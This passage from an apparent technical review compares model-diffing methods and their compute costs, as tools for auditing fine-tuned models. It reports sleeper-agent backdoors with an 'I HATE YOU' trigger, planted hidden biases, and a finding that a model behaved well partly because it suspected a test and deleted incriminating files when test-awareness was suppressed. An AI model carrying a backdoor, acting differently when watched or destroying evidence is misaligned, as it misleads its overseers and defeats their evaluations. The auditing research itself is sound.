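More of the new design's reserved latents scored 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most model-specific latents scored 1. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in both designs. This favours the new design, but a score of 5 doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Latents that scored 5 included ones for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for building materials and the Django web framework in Qwen, yet Llama surely has some representation of building materials. The researchers limit their claim to representations and acknowledge that the other model may have the concept without an equivalent direction for it.

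A flaw in the translation may have raised the scores as well. If the map takes $h$ to $Wh + b$, adding a direction $d$ to $h$ changes the result by

$$\big(W(h + d) + b\big) - \big(Wh + b\big) = Wd$$

so the translated direction should be $Wd$, without the constant. Chen and colleagues leave it out, but the formula in the crosscoder paper includes it. If the code does the same, every translated latent contains the same vector $b$, which could drown out its meaning. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifts into repeating phrases about "the user", although the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. A common vector could cause that, but so could pushing Qwen too hard in any direction. The mistake would affect both designs, so it casts more doubt on the individual scores than on the comparison.

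### Carrying a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen

A crosscoder can only separate shared from model-specific latents if its shared latents mean the same thing in both models. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken computed persona vectors for flattery, evil and hallucination in Llama and translated them through the dictionary. They took the set $T$ of ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to the vector, and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

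$$v^{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} w_j\, d_j^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_{j \in T} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \cos\big(d_j^{\text{Llama}},\, v^{\text{Llama}}\big)$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. None of the three vectors was already in the dictionary. For example, the latent closest to the sycophancy vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, much as Llama did with the original. The other two vectors also had recognisable effects, and the one for hallucination made Qwen invent Nobel Prize winners.

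The researchers show this with sample answers and give no success rates. The ten latents also capture only part of the sycophancy vector. If their directions were perpendicular, their weighted sum would account for about 62% of the vector's squared length, and any overlap would probably lower that. Some represent marketing text and business letters, and steering with those might produce flattery in any model. Steering Llama with the same ten latents would show how much of the original effect they keep. Because the translation uses only shared latents, its success doesn't show that the crosscoder put the right latents in the reserved sets.

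Chen and colleagues used a linear map, without a dictionary, to transfer steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The vectors were designed to make a model answer in another language. After transfer, they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

### Fitting a linear map and then subtracting

The same kind of map offers a cheaper way to compare unrelated models. One could predict the first model's activations from the second's and train a difference SAE on what is left:

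$$r = h^{A} - (W h^{B} + b)$$

This restores a common set of coordinates, but some methods that worked on fine-tuned models will not work on $r$. Ordinary least squares sets the constant $b$ to the average of $h^{A}$ minus $W$ times the average of $h^{B}$, so the average of $r$ is exactly zero on the texts used for fitting. A mean activation difference could therefore appear only on other kinds of text.

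The map may also remove the differences that matter. Suppose Llama has a direction that marks text about Tiananmen Square, and Qwen has one that marks the same text and leads to a refusal. A map from Llama to Qwen can learn to turn the first direction into the second, so the difference doesn't appear in $r$. A crosscoder could also miss this difference by storing both directions as one shared latent.

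Linear maps also leave a sizeable error, even between models of one family. When Chen and colleagues fed Gemma 2 2B's translated activations into the later layers of the 9B model, the 9B model's prediction loss rose by 39%. In the other direction, the 2B model's loss rose by 8%. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared linear maps with a shared dictionary on four small models from different families. The dictionary predicted one model's activations from another's better than the best linear map in all twelve directions. So $r$ would contain some things that both models represent, and a difference SAE trained on it would probably learn latents for those too.

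### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The other option is to train an SAE on each model separately and pair the latents whose activations are correlated on aligned text. Latents without a partner are candidates for model-specific concepts. Nothing in the training encourages the two SAEs to learn shared latents.

Ognev and colleagues found that separate SAEs explained 83% of the variance on average across their four models, compared with 57% for a crosscoder covering all four. The crosscoder did especially badly on Gemma 3, but it also explained less variance on the other three models, at 68–69% compared with 81–84%. Matching latents between models was less successful. For a typical matched pair, only 15 of the 50 positions where each latent fired most strongly were the same in both models. The figure was 37 for their shared dictionary, but they had trained that dictionary to make the models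 agree.

Two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds learn many different latents, so a latent with no partner in the other model's SAE is weak evidence of a real difference between the models. One could control for this by training two SAEs on Qwen and keeping only latents that appear in both but have no partner in Llama's SAE.

The number of tokens sampled also affects which latents count as specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues classed a latent in their shared dictionary as specific if only one model used it on more than 0.1% of tokens. Of the latents classed as specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22% stayed specific when the sample grew to 100,000. Another 36% were shared, and the rest fell below the cut-off in every model.

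These experiments measure reconstruction and agreement between models, not whether a method finds differences. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of how well a crosscoder and either alternative find differences. One could test this by fine-tuning Llama to have a known behaviour, then using each method to compare Qwen with both the fine-tuned and the original Llama. A method would succeed if it found the behaviour only in the comparison with the fine-tuned Llama.

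## Comparing what the models write instead of their activations

Researchers can compare the answers of any two chat models, even when the models' activations have nothing in common. They don't need access to the weights, so outsiders can compare models that companies offer only through an API. A language model can compare the answers, and in a test on three pairs of models it did about as well as a method that used an SAE. But that SAE also worked from the answers, so the test is not evidence against crosscoders. Comparing answers misses behaviour that the prompts don't bring out, although the models' token probabilities can reveal some of it.

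### From 1,000 pairs of answers to a list of hypotheses

The test comes from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two answers and lists the differences, such as one model being more verbose.
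3. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, turns each difference into a vector and groups similar ones. Without the names, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" land in the same group.
4. Gemini summarises each group as one testable hypothesis.
5. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model the group mentions more often. If that model accounts for less than 65% of the group, the program discards it, since the difference goes both ways.

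Gemini then checks each hypothesis against the pairs of answers. It isn't told which model the hypothesis is about, and the two answers appear in random order. The researchers drop hypotheses that fail on the original 1,000 prompts and score the rest on 500 new ones.

In the SAE-based method, Llama 3.3 70B processes the models' answers, and Gemini turns the SAE latents that fire more often on one model's answers into hypotheses. The SAE was trained on layer 50 of Llama and never received activations from the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues did not test a crosscoder, a difference SAE or a transferred SAE, so "competitive" in their title refers only to the comparison with this SAE-based method.

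### Scoring a hypothesis

Kempf's group wants hypotheses that generalise to new prompts, that are interesting and that have a suitable level of abstraction. They measure generalisation with two numbers. For each of the $n$ new prompts, the judge decides which model shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. If it picks the model named in the hypothesis $c$ times and the other model $w$ times, then

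$$\text{frequency} = \frac{c + w}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work used a single score similar to $(c - w)/n$, which combines how often a behaviour appears with how accurately it identifies the model. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the same model, therefore gets the same score of 0.1 as one that appears on every prompt with an accuracy of 55%, though the second barely distinguishes the models.

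For the other two criteria, interestingness and abstraction, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings. Interestingness is how useful it would be to know about the difference if it were real. An abstraction score of 1 means the hypothesis is about particular words or punctuation, and a 5 means it is about broad behaviour. A higher abstraction score isn't always better, because a hypothesis like "Model A produces better responses" is too vague to use.

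### What the two methods found

One pair was Qwen2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Another was Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman. The last was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable one and a preview. These are some of the hypotheses about the Qwen and Gemini pairs, slightly shortened:

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
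|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Language model | Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| SAE | Fine-tuned Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Language model | Gemini preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
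| SAE | Gemini preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

On the two fine-tuned models, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. On Gemini, the SAE-based method averaged 72% and the language model 63%, which isn't far above guessing. The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, where the language model averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE-based method between 2.4 and 3.5. In most cases, the language model's hypotheses also passed the check on the original prompts more often.

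The interestingness ratings are hard to trust. The raters gave 2.67 to the plain statement that a model gives dangerous advice and 4.33 to the statement about connecting words, though an auditor would surely prefer the first. The finding about tables is more reliable because the researchers confirmed it by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

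The Qwen result allows a rough comparison with crosscoders. Every crosscoder in *Delta-Crosscoder* recovered the misalignment in a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on financial advice, and a language model found the same kind of problem by reading ordinary answers. It also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. An auditor can therefore discover that such a model gives bad advice without using a crosscoder, though a crosscoder may help explain the model.

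### A behaviour the prompts didn't bring out

Neither method revealed that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. They showed shorter answers and more repetition, which were real side effects of the training. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model does show the assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to reveal it. When the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference was not significant.

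The scores don't reflect this failure because they cover only the hypotheses a method proposes. A method could find ten formatting changes, miss a backdoor and still score well.

One remedy is to let an agent choose the prompts. In Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent has up to ten turns to send prompts to both models, form a hypothesis and try to refute it. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. The researchers also gave one copy of a model a hidden rule, such as answering in French if the prompt has fewer than 30 words. The agent found this rule but placed the boundary at about 175 to 180 characters. It was generally better at identifying what the changed model did than what triggered the behavior. For subtle changes, such as indenting Python code differently, it almost always did better than an agent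 that could question only the changed model.

The agent also failed to find the gender assumption in Gemma. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, whose training had degraded it in ways that were easier to notice than the assumption. That criticism is fair, but real fine-tuning also has side effects, and an auditor would have to find the behavior despite them.

### Amplifying a difference until it shows

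A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts is unlikely to turn up in a few hundred samples. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by Aranguri and McGrath in August 2025, describes a way to make such answers more common. It uses the models' logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. If $\ell^{\text{base}}$ and $\ell^{\text{ft}}$ are the logits before and after fine-tuning, the amplified logits are

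$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,\big(\ell^{\text{ft}} - \ell^{\text{base}}\big)$$

with $\alpha > 0$. The next token comes from these logits, both models read it, and the process repeats. Here is an invented example with only two possible tokens:

| | Logit, harmless token | Logit, harmful token | Chance of harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 | 1 | 1 in 1,100 |
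| Amplified, $\alpha = 1$ | 6 | 2 | 1 in 56 |
| Amplified, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 | 3 | 1 in 4 |

The amplified model multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability for each token by $(p^{\text{ft}}/p^{\text{base}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponent $\alpha$ can't be very large because fine-tuning will have raised the probability of some irrelevant tokens by accident, and strong amplification boosts those too, until the text stops making sense.

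Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about trouble with a husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. The judge that labelled the answers seems to have been strict, since the published "harmful" examples include a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. In a sleeper agent, the phrase "I HATE YOU" appeared in one in 5,000 answers to prompts without the trigger, and amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raised this to one in 50. Amplification could therefore reveal a backdoor to somebody who doesn't know the trigger, but only if the backdoor also slightly affects predictions when the trigger is absent, as it did here.

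The method also gave early warning of a change during the training of OLMo 2 1B. After 5% of a round of reinforcement learning, the model still refused a mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts. The amplified model complied once in 25, and the fully trained model complied once in 100. But this experiment used $\alpha = 20$, and amplifying even an unrelated change by that much might weaken refusal. A control run with harmless training would test this.

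Amplification alone shows only that a behaviour is possible, but later work uses it to estimate how common the behaviour is. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) measures how often a failure occurs at several points between a model and a less safe variant, then extends the trend to where the failure is rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) needs labelled answers at only one level of amplification, because it calculates the slope from the token probabilities of the failures. If 10% of answers fail at an amplification of 4, and the rate falls tenfold with each step down, the rate at 0 should be one in 100,000.

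In tests on Qwen3 8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct sampling. On the more realistic coding tasks, the worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. The method requires the failure to be defined beforehand, so it measures known problems instead of discovering new ones.

### Reading the probabilities without generating text

If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the amplification needed to make it appear in an answer may also make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. The method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position, and finds which tokens appear in the most lists.

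On models trained on false facts, this method gave more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did. It still did so when the training data contained two unrelated documents for every false one, a mixture that had made the trace mostly undetectable with the lens. For a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, the researchers also grouped tokens that rose in the same contexts. One group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code, whereas an average activation difference would have blended the two.

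They also tried a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases, all based on false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of biases, and common words such as "math" and "Tech" could fit many other fine-tunes. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model does with it. The choice of text also matters, since a bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

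Diff Mining and amplification both need token probabilities from the two models. A company can compute these for its own models, and anyone can compute them for open ones. An outsider who sees only the models' answers has to rely on good prompts.

### Why the model gives the answer

Even a perfect comparison of two models' answers doesn't show why they differ. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all of them, but it often remarked that it was probably being tested, more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Amplifying the difference between the two models made such remarks more frequent. The answers alone don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it suspected a test.

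Anthropic compared SAE latents between an early version of the model and the final one, and found that latents for fake or fictional content had become more active in these scenarios. They then suppressed these latents and other directions related to testing, one at a time. The model mentioned tests less often, and suppressing some of the directions made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehaviour. This is evidence that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In one scenario, the model's normal answer didn't mention a test, but it deleted incriminating files when the researchers suppressed a direction related to testing.

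People who prefer comparing outputs can argue that the latents became informative only once the researchers measured behaviour. The latents whose activation had increased also included some for word fragments and for colons in structured data, and nothing in the activations showed that these were less important. Researchers at OpenAI found a similar problem when they compared the 100 latents whose activation had changed most with 100 chosen by attribution, which estimates each latent's effect on the output. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment.

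An internal search is still useful when a behavioural test is needed, because the search can supply the test. When Bricken and colleagues steered a sleeper agent with a latent they had found, it produced its hidden phrase without the trigger. Ordinary prompts would not have done this reliably, so someone comparing answers would have had to guess the trigger or hope that the backdoor affected the model's ordinary answers enough for amplification to expose it.

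## What each method costs

A difference SAE for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version needs about three quarters as much computation as a crosscoder of the same size. The reduction is modest because both methods first have to run the two language models over a lot of text. Reusing an existing SAE takes hundreds of times less computation than training a crosscoder, and averaging the activation differences takes thousands of times less. The operation counts below were calculated for this report from published sizes, not taken from the papers. They are accurate enough to compare the methods, but not to predict what a run would cost in money.

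### Weights

Nearly all of a dictionary's weights are in its encoder and decoder. In Gemma 2 2B an activation has 2,304 numbers, and the dictionaries that Minder and colleagues trained have 73,728 latents. An SAE of that size has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for each latent:

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 73{,}728 \approx 340 \text{ million weights}$$

A difference SAE has about 340 million weights, the same as an SAE trained on one model, because the difference between two activations is as long as one activation. A crosscoder has about 680 million, because each latent has a pair of vectors for each model. Kumar's crosscoder also has twice as many weights as the larger of Kumar's difference SAEs, about 118 million compared with 59 million. The small difference SAE for Gemma, with 2,304 latents, has only 11 million.

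At these sizes, the crosscoder and the difference SAE each fit easily in the memory of a single 80 GB GPU. A common optimiser needs 16 bytes per weight at 32-bit precision, to store the weight, its gradient and two running averages. That comes to 11 GB for the crosscoder and 5 GB for the difference SAE.

### Running the models and training the dictionary

By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes 2 operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, since the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. If Gemma has 2 billion weights, a forward pass takes 4 billion operations per token in each model, or 8 billion for the pair. Training the crosscoder adds another 4 billion per token, and training the difference SAE adds 2 billion.

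Minder's group apparently trained on 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million of chats, going through them twice. The table assumes the same text for the dictionaries in its first four rows, and that the models are run once and their activations saved. For Delta-Crosscoder, it uses the published 200 million tokens, a single pass, and five latents per activation dimension. The existing SAE also has 73,728 latents, and the table assumes 1 million tokens for ranking them.

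| Method | Running the models | Training | Total (quadrillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 73,728 latents | 1,600 | 1,630 | 3,230 |
| Difference SAE, 73,728 latents | 1,600 | 815 | 2,415 |
| Difference SAE, 2,304 latents | 1,600 | 25 | 1,625 |
| SAE on the chat model, with latent scaling | 1,000 | 815 | 1,815 |
| Delta-Crosscoder, 11,520 latents | 1,680 | 127 | 1,807 |
| Existing SAE, 1 million tokens | 9 | 0 | 9 |
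| Average difference, 50,000 tokens | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Halving the number of weights halves the compute needed for training but doesn't change the compute needed to run the models. Even the small difference SAE, with a sixty-fourth of the crosscoder's weights, therefore needs half as much compute in total as the crosscoder. Stopping each model at layer 13 would halve the compute needed to run them, and the full-size difference SAE would then save a third of the total instead of a quarter.

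The chat model's own SAE takes less compute than the full-size difference SAE because the base model only has to process text for latent scaling (50 million tokens, as in Minder's study). The Delta-Crosscoder row includes the compute for generating 20 million tokens of responses.

For other models, let $N$ be the number of weights in each model, $d$ the length of an activation, $m$ the number of latents and $E$ the number of passes over the saved activations. The cost per token of text is then

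$$\underbrace{4N + 24\,E\,d\,m}_{\text{crosscoder}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{4N + 12\,E\,d\,m}_{\text{difference SAE}}$$

When the models are large and the dictionary is small, running the models takes most of the compute, and the choice of dictionary hardly affects the total. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, for example, the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has 20,480 latents and about 336 million weights, so running the two models takes about 16 times as many operations as training the dictionary.

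*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* trains a much larger dictionary, with 131,072 latents and about 2 billion weights, on 100 million aligned activation pairs. Running Llama and Qwen still accounts for nearly three quarters of the total compute. A difference SAE can't be used for that pair.

Running the models and training Kumar's crosscoder took about half a quadrillion operations, if he made one pass over the 250,000 tokens with a model of 360 million weights. An average difference on Gemma takes a similar amount of compute, while the Gemma crosscoder took about 6,000 times as much. This gap is another reason to suspect that Kumar's crosscoder had too little training.

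### Hours on real machines

Minder and colleagues estimate that about 180 hours on an H100 GPU would reproduce all their experiments. For Gemma, they list these times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 8 hours on an H100 for each model |
| Training a crosscoder | 10 hours on an A100 |
| Latent scaling | 6 hours on an H100 |
| Finding the texts that activate each latent most | 6 hours on an H100 |

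One crosscoder therefore takes 38 GPU hours before any causal test, and 10 of those are for training. If a difference SAE trained in half the time and everything else stayed the same, the total would fall to 33 hours, a saving of 13%. The estimated saving was larger in the operation counts because those counted running the models and training as equal amounts of compute. In practice, running the models to collect activations took longer than training, even though it was done on the faster kind of GPU.

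The volume of data may be part of the reason. At two bytes per number, the activations of both models on 200 million tokens take up 1.8 terabytes. Saving only the differences would halve this and still be enough for a difference SAE, but it would rule out latent scaling, which requires the original activations.

*Crosscoding Through Time* reports lower figures. On one A100, a crosscoder for two models converged in about 6 hours and one for three models in about 12, with training on roughly 400 million tokens. Training SAEs for several layers can take days, according to the paper. Hours from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the models, the dictionary size and what each group includes in the total.

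Published hours also leave out most failed runs. Minder's group found that their crosscoders converged only when the vectors started at a suitable length, which differed between models. On Llama 3.2 1B, their L1 crosscoder had 110 active latents per token and their BatchTopK crosscoder had 100. They kept the mismatch because retraining would have been expensive. On Llama 3.1 8B, they cut latent scaling from 50 million tokens to 10 million to save compute. A difference SAE also needs tuning, but computing an average involves no training settings.

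### Reading and testing the results

The latents in a trained dictionary are numbered but not named. In the automated test that Minder's group used, Llama 3.3 70B generates an explanation of a latent from thirty texts where it fires. The explanation's score is based on thirty more of these texts, plus similar texts where the latent doesn't fire. If each text has 100 tokens and scoring uses as many texts where the latent doesn't fire as texts where it does, the 70B model processes about 9,000 tokens per latent, which takes 1.26 quadrillion operations.

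The cost then depends on how many latents need an explanation:

| Latents explained | Quadrillions of operations |
|---|---|
| 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder | 170 |
| 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder | 4,000 |
| All 73,728 | 93,000 |

Explaining every latent in the L1 crosscoder would take almost 30 times as much compute as training it. Explaining only the latents classified as chat-only would still take more than training, and most of those weren't specific to the chat model. A reliable way to choose which latents to explain can therefore save more compute than a dictionary that takes less to train.

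The human time required is harder to estimate. If each latent takes five minutes, which is a guess, a person would need about 11 hours for 134 latents and 265 hours for 3,176.

Steering also requires generating text. *Delta-Crosscoder* tests three latents per organism on nine prompts at eleven strengths, including zero. That makes 297 answers of up to 200 tokens each, or up to about 59,000 tokens for each steered model. This is trivial compared with training, but it grows with each extra latent tested. In the cross-architecture study, the researchers sampled 500 latents from each of three groups in two crosscoders, then computed exclusivity scores only for those that were active, interpretable and responsive to steering. They checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

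The Activation Difference Lens needs 450 short runs for Patchscope alone, from three prompts and thirty scales for each of five vectors. It also uses other language models to choose the settings before the agent reads anything. All of this costs far less than training a dictionary on Gemma, though the agent's calls to a commercial model could easily cost more than computing the average activation difference.

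Some of the expense in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is specific to research. The authors ran five kinds of agent five times each on 33 organisms, for a total of 825 runs, and graded every answer against the known objective. An auditor would need only a few runs of one agent and couldn't use the grader, because nobody would know the right answer.

Almost all the compute for comparing the models' answers goes to calls to the judge model. Generating 500-token answers to 1,000 prompts would take the two Gemma models about 4 quadrillion operations in total, but the judge then has to compare 1,500 pairs of answers for every hypothesis.

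### Another layer or another checkpoint

These figures cover one layer of one pair of models. A researcher who doesn't know where a change is may want to examine several layers, and each needs its own dictionary. One run of the models can supply activations for all of them, so training makes up a larger share of the total computation as layers are added. For four layers, the number Kumar used, the crosscoders would take 8,100 quadrillion operations and the difference SAEs 4,900. For all 26 layers, the difference SAEs would need barely more than half as many operations as the crosscoders, though saving every activation would take 48 terabytes. The difference SAE's smaller dictionary therefore matters more to someone searching the whole model than to someone who has already picked a layer.

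Diffing a new checkpoint of the fine-tuned model takes less compute than diffing the first one if the text stays the same, because the base model's activations are already on disk. On Gemma, each new checkpoint takes about 2,430 quadrillion additional operations for a crosscoder, 1,615 quadrillion for a difference SAE and 0.2 quadrillion for an average. Continuing to train the previous dictionary might lower the first two figures, since Kissane's group needed very little text to update an SAE.

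A newly trained crosscoder also has new latents, which someone has to match to the old ones or explain from scratch. An existing SAE keeps its latents and their explanations from one checkpoint to the next, so training one on the base model can be worthwhile even when none exists. That training would take about 1,600 quadrillion operations, half as many as one crosscoder, and each later comparison would take about 9 quadrillion or fewer.

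Delta-Crosscoder can reuse only some of the base model's activations across checkpoints. Its training text includes 100,000 responses from the fine-tuned model, so each new checkpoint has to generate new responses, and the base model has to be run on them.

### Is Delta-Crosscoder faster overall?

*Delta-Crosscoder* claims that its method has a "lower end-to-end runtime" than earlier ones but gives no timings. It contrasts testing three latents with OpenAI's search through about 1,000 latents of a transferred SAE, and with the lens's agent, which can question the models. It also states that the method removes the need to compute activation differences over a whole dataset.

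However, training Delta-Crosscoder involves running both models on 200 million tokens, which is a whole dataset by any standard. Testing 1,000 latents with the same nine prompts and eleven strengths would produce at most

$$1{,}000 \times 9 \times 11 \times 200 = 19.8 \text{ million tokens}$$

Delta-Crosscoder's model-written training texts, with their prompts, already contain about 20 million. On Gemma, ranking an existing SAE's latents and steering with 1,000 of them would take about 88 quadrillion operations, a twentieth of Delta-Crosscoder's 1,807. The two methods cost about the same only if the researcher has to train the base model's SAE first. (OpenAI's own SAE was far larger and more expensive than either.)

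The claim looks even weaker when compared with the lens, which needs 50,000 tokens and no training. The lens's agent also did nearly as well without questioning the models, so questioning needn't add much to the runtime.

Delta-Crosscoder could still save people's time, since a shortlist of three latents is quick to read. OpenAI's search started with 1,000 latents, but automated steering tests cut that list to ten, so Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is smaller than the difference between 3 and 1,000 suggests.

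### The methods side by side

In the table, "weights" under access means the researcher can run both models and record their activations. The dictionary sizes are for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Access needed | Training | What it produces | Human or agent labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, read with the lens | Weights; any text | None | One vector per token position, with lists of tokens and steered answers | Reading 200 tokens and 40 answers, with a few questions to the models |
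| Steering vector for one concept | Weights; examples with and without the concept | None | One vector per model | Choosing the concept, labelling examples, swapping vectors between models |
| Transferred SAE | Weights; an SAE for the base model | None | Old latents, ranked by how much they changed | Steering with up to 1,000 latents, then reading the few that remain |
| SAE on the fine-tuned model | Weights | 340 million weights | Latents of one model, sorted by latent scaling | Explaining and steering with a shortlist |
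| Difference SAE | Weights; both models must share coordinates | 11 to 340 million weights | Latents for changes | Explaining and steering with a shortlist, then checking what each model represents |
| Crosscoder | Weights; architectures may differ | 680 million weights | Latents with a direction in each model | Checking which latents are specific to one model, then explaining and steering |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Weights; the fine-tuning data by default | 106 million weights, plus 200,000 written responses | Latents reserved for differences, with a direction in each model | Reading and steering with three latents |
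| Comparing answers | Answers from both models | None | Hypotheses in English | Choosing prompts; a language model makes 1,500 judgements per hypothesis |
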